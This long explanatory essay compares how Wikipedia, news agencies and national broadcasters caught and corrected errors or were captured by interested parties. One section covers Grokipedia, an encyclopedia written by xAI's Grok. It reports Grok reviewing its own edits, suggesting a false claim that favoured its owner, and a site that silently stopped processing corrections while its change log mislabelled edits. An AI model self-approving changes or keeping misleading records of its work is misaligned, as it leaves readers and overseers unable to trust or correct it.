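Wikipedia, which started in January 2001, lets nearly anyone edit nearly any article. Many people doubted that this could produce anything reliable. In 2005 the journal *Nature* tested it by sending experts pairs of science articles on their subjects, one from Wikipedia and one from the *Britannica*'s website, without telling them which was which. It got back 42 usable reviews. The reviewers found eight serious errors, four in each encyclopedia. They also found 162 smaller factual errors, omissions or misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in the *Britannica*, which is about four per Wikipedia article and three per *Britannica* article.

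In March 2006 the *Britannica*'s publisher demanded a retraction. It said that *Nature* had sent reviewers excerpts and then counted the missing material as omissions, and that some texts were stitched together from several articles or taken from a children's edition. It also complained that *Nature* had not checked the reviewers' claims, many of which the publisher considered wrong or matters of opinion, and had claimed in its headline that Wikipedia came close when Wikipedia had a third more errors. *Nature* refused to retract. It conceded that some texts were composites, but replied that it had used excerpts from both encyclopedias and that reviewers who did not know the source could not have favoured either.

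Blind reviewing rules out favouritism, but it would not correct for the excerpts if they had hurt one encyclopedia more than the other, so the exact ratio of errors is doubtful. The study is better evidence that both encyclopedias contained plenty of mistakes, even in science, which was probably Wikipedia's strongest subject. Wikipedia's volunteers posted the reviewers' list of errors on a public page and worked through it within weeks.

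Later studies found that Wikipedia's accuracy varied by subject. Lucy Holman Rector (2008) checked nine history articles and judged 80 percent of Wikipedia's statements accurate, compared with 95 percent or more in other reference works. Jona Kräenbring and colleagues (2014) compared what Wikipedia said about 100 drugs with pharmacology textbooks and found 99.7 percent of it accurate, though about a sixth of the textbook material was missing. Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu compared 3,918 pairs of articles on American politics and found more political slant in Wikipedia than in the *Britannica*, but a smaller difference in heavily revised articles.

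Wikipedia's editors repair obvious damage quickly. Fernanda Viégas, Martin Wattenberg and Kushal Dave (2004) found that when someone deleted most of an article, editors restored it in less than three minutes half the time. Plausible falsehoods last longer. The philosopher P. D. Magnus (2008) inserted 36 made-up claims into articles about dead philosophers, and within 48 hours other editors had removed between a third and a half of them. In 2005 an anonymous editor wrote that the journalist John Seigenthaler had been a suspect in the Kennedy assassinations, and the claim stayed up for four months. Srijan Kumar, Robert West and Jure Leskovec (2016) studied hoax articles that were eventually caught and found that about one in a hundred had survived for more than a year.

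### What Wikipedia's rules do to an error

By then Wikipedia had itself become a central authority on knowledge. *The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History* (2026) lists it among the world's ten most popular websites.

Wikipedia's editors detect errors partly through watchlists, which show them every new change to the articles they care about. Automated programs undo crude vandalism and do other routine work. By 2009 they made about 16 percent of edits to the English edition, according to *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2025). Wikipedia also requires that editors be able to attribute information to a reliable published source, so someone who knows nothing about a subject can still look up the source and see whether it supports the sentence.

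A reader who finds an error can fix it at once or raise it on the article's talk page, where editors argue in public. No office has to admit the error first. The person who corrects a mistake is usually not the one who made it, and most editors use pseudonyms, so few reputations suffer. The article's history keeps the old and new versions, the editor's name or IP address and, usually, a short reason for the change. A correction recorded this way meets the definition of a revision, although the article itself carries no notice and few readers open the history.

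Everyone who visits the page afterwards sees the corrected text, but people who had already read or copied the old version are not told about the change. In 2008 an American student added, as a joke, that the coati, a relative of the raccoon, was also known as the "Brazilian aardvark". Newspapers and a university press book repeated the name, and editors could then cite those publications as evidence for it. The joke lasted about six years. The citation rule depends on sources being independent, so in this case it made things worse.

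The process depends on enough people watching an article and disagreeing with each other. Britta Gustafson, who has edited Wikipedia since its first year, wrote on Techdirt in July 2026 that many of the most popular articles are comprehensive but that the next tier does not consistently get close attention. Entire language editions can have the same problem. In 2020 a Reddit user pointed out that an American teenager who did not speak Scots had spent about seven years writing more than 20,000 articles for the Scots Wikipedia in oddly spelled English.

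The Croatian edition had enough speakers, but a small group of nationalist administrators took control of it. They blocked editors who disagreed with them, and articles played down the crimes of Croatia's fascist regime in the Second World War, including those at the Jasenovac concentration camp. Croatian newspapers reported on this in 2013, and the education minister told students to use the English edition instead. The group still kept control until about 2020, when the wider Wikimedia community banned its most prominent member. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia, published an outside expert's account of the takeover in 2021.

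All the formal mechanisms were in place during those years. Anyone could read the talk pages and edit histories, which later helped to document what had happened. But the administrators had removed the protection for dissent, and the people who would have acted on this public record had lost their accounts. The foundation, meanwhile, had long left each community to run its own edition.

### Grokipedia

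On 27 October 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its AI model, Grok. Musk had accused Wikipedia of left-wing bias and called it "Wokepedia". The site opened with 885,279 articles and had more than six million by the following August, according to *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026). It gets far fewer visits than Wikipedia. The traffic firm Similarweb estimated 6.7 million in June 2026, ranking it around 11,000th among the world's websites. But AI systems also cite Grokipedia, and an analysis in March 2026 found about 356,000 such citations, compared with roughly 25 million for Wikipedia.

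#### Who can change an article

Readers cannot edit Grokipedia themselves, but they can mark a passage and suggest a change, which Grok accepts or rejects. In *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News* (Savage, 2026), a Wikipedia editor who had submitted more than 100 suggestions explained that users cite sources and try to persuade the AI to change its mind.

Grok also suggests edits of its own. By early 2026 these made up more than three-quarters of all suggestions, according to an analysis by Columbia University's Tow Center reported in CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026). The analysis found that Grok accepted about two-thirds of its own suggestions and 70 percent of those from humans. Grok therefore does some filtering, but if the same model writes the article, proposes the change and rules on it, an error in the model can pass through all three stages.

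On 31 January 2026, a day after the US government released a batch of files about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, Grok suggested adding to the entry on Musk, the encyclopedia's owner, that the files had never mentioned him. The new batch mentioned him several times. Nothing in the episode shows that Musk was involved, and a model could make such a mistake without any instruction. However, CJR also cites a *New York Times* analysis according to which Musk had previously manipulated Grok's answers case by case, so the risk of capture is real.

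#### The record of changes

Each article has a public list of suggested edits and decisions. In the first months, the median suggestion got a decision in about three minutes. The decisions stopped around 24 April 2026. DiResta and Robertson collected 225,496 suggestions from 34,519 pages and found 13,002 still waiting in August. They also compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after that date and found no changes to the text. SpaceX, which Musk also runs, went public in June, but its entry still did not say so. The site continued to accept corrections without telling readers that it had stopped processing them.

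The list was also unreliable. A mass rewrite of the site in March apparently removed the exact passages that old suggestions referred to, and the software then relabelled many accepted edits as rejected. An archive from the launch shows ten approved edits to the entry on the actress Prunella Scales. Nine of them later appeared as rejected, although the article seemed to include their content.

This looks like a software fault rather than an attempt to hide anything, but readers who want to know what changed and why are misled in a similar way to readers of a doctored record. Outsiders noticed the relabelling only because the Tow Center had saved its own copy of the log, much as foreign libraries had kept the pages about Beria.

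#### Sources and accuracy

*What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) compared nearly all of Grokipedia's launch articles with Wikipedia's. A notice on 56 percent of them said the text was adapted from Wikipedia, and these were close to copies. Some articles without the notice were copies too. An entry on an Indian power station repeated Wikipedia's wording, including the mistake "Commissioned on 1996". This copying makes Grokipedia less of an alternative to Wikipedia than it seems, because readers who switch can find the same errors.

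Sources got worse in the articles that Grok had rewritten more. Across the site, 5.5 percent of articles cited at least one source that Wikipedia has blacklisted, compared with 0.6 percent of the matching Wikipedia articles. Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times. Wikipedia's blacklist is not a neutral measure of its competitor, and Triedman works part-time for a Wikimedia company. But Triedman and Mantzarlis got a similar result with reliability scores that did not come from Wikipedia.

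A year later Mehdizadeh and colleagues examined nearly 600,000 citations in 1,000 pairs of Wikipedia and Grokipedia articles, chosen from those that Wikipedia's editors had revised most. Grokipedia's articles were longer but had 21.8 citations per thousand words, compared with Wikipedia's 34.0. The share of citations to academic work was 2.7 times as high on Wikipedia, while the share to material such as personal blogs and social media posts was 4.9 times as high on Grokipedia. The gap in academic sources was widest in history and society, where they made up 14 percent of Grokipedia's citations and 36 percent of Wikipedia's.

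Triedman and Mantzarlis had found more academic sites among Grokipedia's most-cited websites than among Wikipedia's. Both results can be true, because the earlier study counted those websites, while the later one classified each cited work, so a scholarly book counted as academic wherever the link led. One likely reason for the shortage of scholarship is that a human editor can go to a library, while Grok depends on what is available on the open web, as Tech Policy Press' *With Grokipedia, Top-Down Control of Knowledge Is New Again* points out.

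The type of source does not settle whether a statement is true, and there is less evidence on accuracy. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) had four AI models rate articles about members of governments for neutrality, and they rated more of Grokipedia's as biased. This is weak evidence because the models may share a slant. Other evidence comes from people who have read their own entries. Grokipedia's original entry on DiResta claimed that her team at Stanford had censored 22 million tweets during the 2020 election. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, she calls this a fabrication.

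The fullest such check is *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (2026) by Bill Adair, who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact. He found 32 errors in Grokipedia's 5,600-word article about him. A second article confused him with a dead player of the same name and said he had spent 19 years in minor league baseball. Both articles were labeled "fact-checked by Grok". He found no errors in Wikipedia's 700-word article about him, though he thought it dwelt on trivial events and left out criticism of his work. A few people's findings about themselves can't establish an error rate for six million articles. But the subject of a biography can catch mistakes that most readers would miss, and *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026) cites evidence that fluent AI text makes people more confident that it is accurate.

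Adair reports that Grokipedia started updating again in late September 2026, after a pause of about five months. In early November it still showed readers' requests and whether Grok had approved them, but not a detailed record of every change like the one Wikipedia keeps. He also thinks Wikipedia could learn from it, because Grok is good at finding obscure details and can add context that human editors have missed.

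Grokipedia may already have improved Wikipedia in another way. Mehdizadeh and colleagues describe a study by Leung and Strumpf of 1.4 million Wikipedia biographies. After Grokipedia launched, the biographies that also had a Grokipedia version attracted more readers and more human editing, and editing increased more where the two versions differed more.

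## News agencies and their control of the wire, 1846 to 1945

Newspapers that took their news by telegraph had minutes to check a report, compared with the months encyclopedia editors had to check an article. Few of these papers had their own reporter at the scene. They relied on *news agencies*, organisations that gather reports and supply them to many papers at once.

In May 1846, two years after the first American telegraph line opened, Moses Yale Beach of the New York *Sun* persuaded four other New York papers to share the cost of getting news from the war with Mexico. According to Smithsonian Magazine, riders carried reports to Montgomery, Alabama, stagecoaches took them to the southernmost telegraph office, in Richmond, Virginia, and the telegraph carried them to New York. This arrangement grew into the Associated Press (AP). By 1851 the Havas agency in Paris, the Wolff agency in Berlin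 and Reuters in London were also in business.

### Why large agencies won

Most of an agency's costs stay the same however many papers it serves. It pays its Paris correspondent the same salary, and the cable company the same fee for his dispatch, whether one paper prints the dispatch or a hundred do.

In a hypothetical example, a year of foreign news costs $50,000 to gather and $100 per newspaper to deliver. An agency with 50 papers can cover its costs by charging each one $1,100. A rival with ten papers has to charge $5,100 for the same news. If it matches the lower price, it takes in $11,000 and loses $40,000 a year. The large agency could double its spending on gathering news to offer a better service and still cover its costs by charging $2,100, less than half of what the rival needs to charge.

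Bakker (2014), in *How They Made News Pay*, uses this kind of reasoning to explain why a few firms dominated the news market from the 1850s, even though its enormous growth in the nineteenth century should have attracted new agencies. Better coverage had become easier to provide, and papers paid well for it. The New York *Herald* offered $500 for every hour it received important European news before its rivals. Established agencies could therefore profit by outspending newcomers. Bakker concedes that nobody can prove this was the only cause, since telegraph lines were scarce and governments favoured their national agencies.

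News is also hard to sell one item at a time. A buyer can't tell what a report is worth until he has heard it, and then he no longer needs to pay for it. Agencies sold subscriptions instead, which papers paid for in advance based on the agency's record. This gave an agency a commercial reason to be accurate, at least where papers could switch to a competitor.

### Membership and Western Union

The AP became a cooperative owned by its member newspapers. In the example above, admitting a fifty-first paper would save each existing member only about $20 a year. A newcomer in the same city could cost a member far more than that in lost readers and advertising. Members therefore had good reason to welcome papers from other towns but keep out local competitors, and the AP's rules long helped them do so. The rules also barred members from selling their local news to outsiders.

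The AP's other advantage was its alliance with Western Union, which owned most American telegraph lines by the late 1860s. *News Over the Wires* (Blondheim, 1994) argues that this alliance gave the AP a monopoly on national news. The two had an exclusive contract and shared offices in New York, according to Revolutions in Communication's *Three monopolies that built the telegraph*, and the AP shielded Western Union from criticism. Anyone starting a rival agency had to find another way to send its news. Congress argued about the arrangement for decades, and *Rehearsal for Media Regulation* (Blondheim, 2004) follows that struggle from 1866 to 1900.

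### How three agencies divided the world

The European agencies avoided competition by agreement. Reuters, Havas and Wolff divided the world into British, French and German spheres and exchanged news with one another until 1914 (Tworek, 2013). Under an 1870 contract, Reuters had the British Empire and much of Asia, Havas had the French empire and southern Europe, and Wolff had Germany, Scandinavia and Russia. South America later went to Havas. The AP joined as the US partner.

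Nalbach writes in *The Grand Telegraphic Alliance* that the agencies gained near-monopolies over the telegraphic news in almost all newspapers, even in distant independent countries. A report from Berlin usually reached a paper in Buenos Aires only if Wolff chose to send it and Havas chose to pass it on. Neither agency was independent of its government. Bakker notes that the German state supported Wolff financially. *Poisoned at the Source* (2011) uses company and official records to show that the agencies relied on firms and governments for subsidies, information and telegraph facilities.

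Kent Cooper, who ran the AP from 1925, complained that the agreements let foreigners decide what the rest of the world read about America, and that these foreigners preferred stories about lynchings and crime. He also had a commercial motive, because he wanted the AP to compete for sales abroad. The AP freed itself from the remaining restrictions in 1934.

### The election of 1876

The most serious accusation against the AP and Western Union is that they helped make Rutherford Hayes president. Samuel Tilden, the Democratic candidate, won the popular vote in 1876 and seemed on election night to have won the presidency. But both parties claimed Florida, Louisiana and South Carolina. A commission set up by Congress gave Hayes every disputed vote, and he won the electoral college by one vote.

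A New America (2010) review of Tim Wu's book *The Master Switch* presents the charge that Western Union and the AP joined forces to get Hayes elected. Western Union had long been close to the Republicans, and William Henry Smith, a senior AP manager, was a friend of Hayes. According to History News Network, Western Union leaked a telegram to the *New York Times* that revealed the Democrats' doubts about their victory, and the paper alerted the Republicans. But Lasar (2011) writes that leading Democrats gave themselves away by asking the *Times* for the latest results, which would have made a leak unnecessary.

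Hoogenboom, a biographer of Hayes, gives the *Times* a smaller role. Daniel Sickles, a former Union general, had already telegraphed Republicans in the disputed states that night, urging them to be vigilant. The paper's managing editor reached party headquarters after six in the morning and reported that AP dispatches gave Florida and Oregon to Hayes.

Western Union's files later hurt the Democrats. American Heritage recounts that leaked copies of the party's telegrams showed it had tried to bribe the officials counting the votes. It also says that Republican agents had gone south with bags of money. In 1878 House Democrats, who had every reason to find evidence against Hayes, set up an inquiry. According to American Heritage, it found nothing of substance linking him to irregularities. However, the inquiry was not mainly about the AP's reporting.

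The evidence points to strong political bias at the top of the AP and poor protection for private telegrams. It does not show that either company decided the election, which depended on violence, fraud and bargaining over three states' returns. Historians can compare the AP's published dispatches with other reports, but they have no similar way to learn who read a private telegram in 1876. According to the Spatial History Project's *Railroaded*, suspicion lasted into the mid-1880s, when a large labour union and rival newspapers believed that the financier Jay Gould, who by then controlled Western Union, had also taken over the AP.

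### The false armistice

Papers that the AP shut out needed another supplier, and in 1907 the publisher E. W. Scripps founded the United Press to sell news to anyone who would pay. Its worst mistake came on 7 November 1918, when it wrongly reported an armistice. German commanders had radioed the Allies that their troops would stop firing that afternoon to let a delegation cross the lines and discuss an armistice. DVIDS's *G-2 Tracks Origins of the False Armistice* describes an American army inquiry that traced the error to this message, because someone had mistaken the local ceasefire for a general one.

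The American naval attaché in Paris passed the story to Admiral Henry Wilson in the port of Brest, and Wilson told Roy Howard, president of the United Press, who was about to sail home. Howard, in *Peace Before It Came*, says that the French censors had left the cable office to join the celebrations. A local telegraph operator had also typed Howard's message in a format that made it look as if censors in Paris had approved it. The message, which announced that the armistice had been signed, left Brest at about 4:20 in the afternoon, or 11:20 in the morning in New York.

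The Baron's *Reuters and the False Armistice of 7 November 1918* reports that the cable announcing the armistice took about six minutes to arrive and that most American towns had the news by mid-afternoon. The news then spread to Latin America, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Hundreds of papers printed it, but they all relied on the same cable, so their number added no evidence that the story was true.

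Some people doubted the report from the start. The State and War Departments had received a similar one from Paris and were waiting for confirmation, and the AP could not confirm the story either. The Atlanta Semi-Weekly Journal (1918) received the United Press report at 11:10 and heard nothing more until 1:15, when the AP sent the State Department's denial. It printed both on its front page. The State Department had issued the denial in Washington at 2:15, just under three hours after the cable left Brest. The department pointed out that the German delegates were not due to meet the Allied commander until five that afternoon, French time, but according to the cable they had signed at eleven that morning.

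The Harrisburg Telegraph (1918), an AP paper, said this discrepancy should have warned any trained newspaperman. It accused its local rival of printing edition after edition when the denials were already in its office. Many readers did not want the correction either. A mob attacked the AP's New York offices, according to The New York Sun's *A False Armistice*, and crowds destroyed newspapers that carried the denial.

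The United Press stood by its story until the next day and corrected it about 21 hours after the official denial. Howard says he cabled a correction about two hours after his original message, but it did not reach his New York office until shortly before noon on 8 November. He had an interest in saying so, though the agency's statement that day, in *Claims Commander at Brest Made Announcement of Signing Armistice*, also put the delay at almost 24 hours. The late cable does not explain why the New York office disregarded the State Department for most of a day. Howard says the office's manager trusted him not to have sent such a story without being sure.

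Reuters spread the same false report in Britain, independently of Howard. The Baron's *The press censors and the Reuter Armistice Bulletin of 7 November 1918* says that Reuters sent its bulletin at 3:58, citing "official American information", and cancelled it at 4:15. By then people were leaving their workplaces, and stoppages at the Welsh docks and mines reduced coal exports by about 50,000 tons. Both agencies' reports came from the same rumour in Paris, but an editor who saw both might reasonably have thought that one confirmed the other. Having several agencies protects readers less when the agencies share a source.

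### Notices to editors

The Reuters notice of 4:15 read "Suppress message of signing armistice". Agencies still send notices like this because they usually reach the public through other organisations and have to ask those organisations to act. An agency sends a *correction* to replace a wrong detail, a *withhold* to ask editors to hold a story while the agency checks it, and a *kill* to tell them not to use it at all.

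Corrections reach newspapers quickly because they travel over the same wire as the mistakes. But each paper still has to pass the correction on to its readers, and some British evening papers had editions announcing the armistice on sale within minutes. The Reuters notice was also not a full revision because it gave no reason, so editors had to guess whether the story was false or merely too early.

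### Plain facts and shared omissions

Despite such failures, the agencies had a good claim to be reliable about events that others could observe. The AP served both Democratic and Republican papers, so a report that pleased one party's editors could anger the other's. Its Washington agent, Lawrence Gobright, called his dispatches "merely dry matters of fact and detail". In *The Associated Press*, Melville Stone drew on his experience as its general manager to argue that a reporter writing for a single newspaper could follow its bias and his mistakes would probably go unchallenged, but one writing for the AP had to be exact. A false report of an armistice could not last long either, because the armies kept fighting and rival agencies had a strong incentive to report that they were.

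This discipline was weaker when the members agreed with each other. A Republican editor would quickly notice an insult to his candidate, but the newspapers' owners were businessmen in both parties, and few had a similar reason to notice when a report left out the strikers' side. In 1913 the socialist magazine *The Masses* accused the AP of suppressing news of a violent coal strike in West Virginia. It printed a cartoon called "Poisoned at the Source", in which a man representing the agency pours lies into a reservoir of news. The AP had the editor and the cartoonist charged with criminal libel, but prosecutors dropped the case in 1915 without a trial.

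Competing reporters could also agree to withhold news. In May 1945 the AP's Edward Kennedy correctly reported Germany's surrender before an official embargo ended. He and the other correspondents present had accepted the embargo. The AP disavowed his action and dismissed him, and did not apologise until 2012.

### The Chicago *Sun* and the Supreme Court

In December 1941 Marshall Field III, a department-store heir, launched the Chicago *Sun* to compete with the *Chicago Tribune*, which belonged to the AP. The *Sun* applied for membership, the *Tribune* objected, and in 1942 the members rejected the application by more than two to one. Even a paper that won such a vote had to pay a fee based on what its local competitors had paid the AP since 1900, which in New York would have been more than a million dollars. The federal government sued the AP under antitrust law.

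The AP argued that the *Sun* could buy its news elsewhere, as it already did from the United Press. In October 1943, Judge Learned Hand, writing for a federal court in New York, agreed that the AP did not have a monopoly but still ruled against it. He reasoned that any report reflects somebody's choices about what to include and how to describe it, so one agency could not substitute for another. The law of free speech, he wrote, presupposes that right conclusions are more likely to come "out of a multitude of tongues" than from any authoritative selection. He acknowledged that many people would always consider this folly, and presented it as a bet the country had made rather than something he could prove.

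The Supreme Court upheld the decision in *Associated Press v. United States* by five votes to three in June 1945. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the Constitution protects the freedom to publish, but not the freedom to combine to keep others from publishing. Justice Owen Roberts, who dissented, feared that the ruling was a first step towards government control of the press. The AP could still choose its members, but it could no longer consider whether an applicant would compete with an existing member. The AP changed its rules and admitted the *Sun* later that year.

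The ruling gave readers of the excluded papers another source of news, as Hand had wanted. But it also let more papers print the same AP dispatches, which may have increased the risk that papers across the country would repeat the same errors. The United Press lost some of its advantage as the supplier to papers the AP refused. It merged with a rival in 1958 and went bankrupt in 1985, though the decline of the afternoon papers it depended on probably hurt it more than the ruling did.

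### The Reuters Trust

Reuters had a different weakness, its closeness to the British government. In the First World War its managing director, Roderick Jones, confidentially arranged to help with official propaganda. The Baron reports that when prosecutors considered charges over the false armistice, several government departments praised the agency's patriotic service, and it received only a reprimand. Jones dealt privately with the government again before the Second World War. He resigned in February 1941 after a dispute with his board over how much he had kept from it.

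Later that year London's newspapers bought half of Reuters from the Press Association, the cooperative of provincial papers that controlled it. The new owners signed a trust agreement requiring that Reuters never pass into the hands of any one interest, group or faction, and that it preserve its integrity, independence and freedom from bias. Trustees would oversee the agreement, somewhat as governing boards oversee public broadcasters.

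The trust guarded against capture but left Reuters as central as before, because it did not give any newspaper a second source. Nor could the trust have prevented the bulletin of 1918, which the agency's staff sent in good faith. When Reuters sold shares to the public in 1984, the trustees received a special share with enough votes to block a takeover.

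## National broadcasters, 1922 to 2026

Reuters and the Associated Press reached the public through newspapers, whose editors could hold back a doubtful story. A radio station reached its listeners directly, and in many countries one organisation ran every station. In Britain this was the British Broadcasting Company (BBC), which radio manufacturers formed in October 1922. Usherwood notes in *The BBC and the General Strike* that the national newspapers disapproved of the new company. They won limits on what it could do, so at first it broadcast news only in the evening and read out bulletins from the news agencies.

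### Why governments licensed radio

Two stations that use the same frequency in the same area interfere with each other, so somebody has to assign frequencies. The United States briefly went without this after a court ruled in 1926 that the commerce secretary could not refuse a station a licence or choose its frequency. Almost 200 new stations went on the air within eight months, and many interfered with existing ones. In 1927 Congress set up a commission to assign frequencies, which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) replaced in 1934.

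Scarce frequencies explain why stations needed licences, but not why a country should have only one broadcaster. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1959 that land is scarce too, and that governments could sell frequencies to the highest bidder. Britain chose a monopoly partly because the Post Office, which issued the licences, found it easier to deal with one company than to choose between rivals. John Reith, who ran the BBC until 1938, believed in what he called "unified control". Harris's *John Reith and the BBC 1922-1939* quotes Reith's aim of giving people "what one believes they should like and will come to like".

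In 1927 the British Broadcasting Company became a public corporation under a royal charter, which sets out its duties and expires after a fixed period, usually about ten years. Households that owned a radio funded the BBC through an annual licence fee, and the government chose its governors. The BBC kept its monopoly on television until 1955 and on radio until 1973.

American stations were private businesses that sold advertising, and many of them took their national news and evening programmes from one of three networks: NBC, CBS and, from the 1940s, ABC. In Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, the ruling party controlled the stations. Germany also tried to stop listeners from turning to other sources by making it a crime to listen to foreign broadcasts from September 1939.

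### The General Strike

In May 1926 British unions called a general strike in support of coal miners who faced pay cuts. The printers joined it, and the University of Warwick's *General Strike Day 1* records that no national newspapers came out on 4 May. The government and the unions each produced a news-sheet, but for nine days the BBC was the main source of national news, and it now broadcast bulletins from the morning onwards.

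The government had the legal power to take over the BBC in an emergency. Winston Churchill, then chancellor, wanted to use it. According to History Workshop, he denied that broadcasters could stay "impartial between the fire and the fire-brigade". The cabinet decided to leave the company alone. Reith wrote in his diary, which Lindsay (2026) quotes, that ministers "know that they can trust us not to be really impartial".

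He had given them reason to think so. The bulletins included some union statements, but the prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, spoke on air and the Labour leader, Ramsay MacDonald, could not reply. The BBC broadcast the Catholic archbishop of Westminster's condemnation of the strike as a sin, while Reith held back a conciliatory appeal by the archbishop of Canterbury for several days. The Labour MP Ellen Wilkinson complained to the *Radio Times*, the BBC's listings magazine, that a service paid for by every class had given only one side. She wrote in the letter, which the Morning Star reprints, that she felt like asking for her licence fee back.

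Reith had consulted the government about MacDonald's request, and Baldwin opposed it. Reith then complained in his diary that ministers would not admit to controlling the BBC and made him take the blame for turning people down. This arrangement suited the government because listeners would have known whose news they were hearing if it had taken over the station.

openDemocracy's *General Strike to Corbyn 90 years of BBC establishment bias* quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who said that Reith preserved the BBC's technical independence "by suppressing news which the government did not want published". According to *Immovable object, irresistible force*, Reith thought that accepting limits on impartiality was the only reliable way to protect the BBC's still fragile independence. He may have been right about 1926, because a company whose licence was about to expire could hardly have won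 a fight with the cabinet. But the same argument could justify accepting limits indefinitely, since the BBC would always have another charter to renew.

### Appeasement and the fourteen-day rule

In its first years the BBC had to avoid all controversial subjects. The government lifted this ban in 1928 at Reith's urging, and the BBC soon put on a debate between the three main parties. It remained cautious about foreign policy. In the 1930s it gave little airtime to parliamentary opponents of appeasement, Britain's policy of making concessions to Hitler to avoid war. Churchill, by then one of these opponents, complained about this for years.

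In September 1938, with Germany threatening Czechoslovakia, the MP Harold Nicolson planned a radio talk on the crisis. The Foreign Office objected to his script, so he gave a harmless talk instead, with a BBC official ready to cut him off if he departed from it. A month later John Coatman, who had previously run the BBC's news, wrote in an internal memorandum that the BBC had taken part in a "conspiracy of silence" and left the public badly informed about the danger. The memorandum went to his superiors, but listeners did not hear of it, and historians found it decades later in the BBC's archives.

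The BBC also restricted itself. In 1944 it decided not to broadcast discussions of any matter that Parliament would debate within the next fortnight, and in 1947 it put this *fourteen-day rule* into an agreement with the main parties. The rule was meant to keep broadcasters from upstaging MPs, but it also kept radio and television from discussing questions just as they became urgent. When the BBC asked to drop the rule in 1955, the government made it a formal order. Newspapers mocked it, and it became hard to defend in the autumn of 1956, when Britain invaded Egypt to regain the Suez Canal and Parliament repeatedly debated the war. The government suspended the rule that December and never restored it.

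During the Suez crisis, the prime minister, Anthony Eden, defended the invasion on air, and the next evening the BBC let the Labour leader, Hugh Gaitskell, call on him to resign. The BBC had failed to let the opposition reply in 1926. Eden's government was furious and had considered taking more control of the BBC's foreign broadcasts, but it backed down. The BBC's legal position had hardly changed in thirty years, but it had gained a reputation, mostly from the Second World War, that made it risky to attack.

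### What the war did for the BBC's reputation

The BBC cooperated with the British officials who censored war news, but it reported defeats such as the fall of Singapore in 1942 fairly plainly. Its senior news editor, R. T. Clark, had argued before the war that the way to strengthen morale was to tell people the truth, even when it was horrible. Hugh Greene, who ran the German-language service, thought that Germans who had heard the BBC admit British defeats would believe it when it reported German ones.

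Listeners could check some of the BBC's wartime reports themselves. A German family that heard their son's unit had surrendered might later get a letter from a prison camp. A broadcaster that expects listeners to check a report has a practical reason not to lie in it, whatever its relations with its own government.

The BBC did worse where nobody could check its reports. On 15 September 1940 it told listeners that the Royal Air Force had shot down 185 German aircraft that day. The true number was about 60. The figure came from the Air Ministry, which had added up the claims of pilots who often shot at the same plane. The ministry published corrected figures only in 1947, after it had seen German records. The mistake was probably honest, but the high figure was welcome news, and the BBC had no independent way to count the losses.

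### German radio before and after capture

In *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany*, Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) studied what happens when a new government takes over a channel that people already listen to. They could not simply compare the votes of radio owners and other people, because households that could afford a radio in 1930 were richer than most and probably differed in other ways that affected how they voted.

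The researchers instead used radio signal strength, which depends on the terrain and on the location and power of the transmitters. Two towns might be equally far from a transmitter and have similar populations and voting histories, but one gets poor reception because it is behind a hill. If their votes start to diverge when political programmes begin, radio is a likely cause. If the gap then reverses when the programmes change political direction, a fixed difference between the towns becomes a much less plausible explanation.

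From 1929 Germany's democratic government broadcast political news that favoured it. Adena and colleagues estimate that the Nazis' share of the vote grew more slowly in places with access to radio, though nationally it still rose from 2.6 percent in 1928 to 18.3 percent in 1930. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 and gained control of the stations. By Germany's last competitive election, on 5 March, they estimate that radio was helping the Nazis.

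Radio continued to help the Nazis afterwards. It brought new members into the party and, once the regime was secure, led more ordinary citizens to commit antisemitic acts and denounce Jews to the authorities. The effect depended on what listeners already believed. Propaganda worked best where antisemitism had historically been strong and backfired where it had been weak.

This is the clearest evidence of what capture does to an existing channel, because control changed while the transmitters and most of the listeners stayed the same. The March election was far from free, as Nazi stormtroopers attacked opponents and the government shut down opposition newspapers. But this happened in towns with both good and bad reception, so it would distort the comparison only if the violence was worse where the signal was stronger. The authorities also put transmitters near large cities, so signal strength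 was not random, and the result depends on the researchers having adjusted well enough for such differences.

The study does not show that radio brought Hitler to power. The Nazis became the largest party in 1932, after three years of mostly unfriendly broadcasts. Radio had not been neutral before 1933 either. The democratic government had used it to defend itself, and in 1932 the chancellor, Franz von Papen, removed the remaining private shareholders and put the stations under tighter central control. The Nazis inherited this system a few months later.

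### The Fairness Doctrine

The United States tried to prevent one-sided broadcasting without putting the government in charge of programmes. Under the Fairness Doctrine, which the FCC adopted in 1949, stations had to spend a reasonable amount of time on controversial issues of public importance and give contrasting views a reasonable opportunity to be heard. They did not have to give each side equal time, and they could choose who spoke. A separate rule covered candidates for office.

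The Supreme Court upheld the fairness doctrine in *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969). A preacher had attacked the journalist Fred Cook on a small Pennsylvania station, Cook wanted free time to reply, and the court ruled unanimously that he should have it. It reasoned that more people wanted to broadcast than there were frequencies, so those who got one had to share it, and that listeners' rights came before the station's.

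Segregationist stations were a good reason to have a rule of this kind. WLBT, a television station in Jackson, Mississippi, favoured segregation and kept people who opposed it off the air. When NBC interviewed the civil rights lawyer Thurgood Marshall in 1955, WLBT cut the broadcast and blamed technical trouble. Black residents and a national church group recorded what the station showed and challenged its licence. The FCC renewed the licence anyway, and a federal court overruled the FCC in 1969.

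Politicians could also use the doctrine against their opponents. Fred Friendly, a former president of CBS News, reported in the 1970s that Democrats had organised complaints against right-wing stations in the 1960s, hoping that the cost of free replies would lead them to drop political programmes. Cook had worked with the party's campaign. A station could avoid complaints by staying away from controversial subjects. This broke its duty to cover them, but the FCC rarely enforced that duty.

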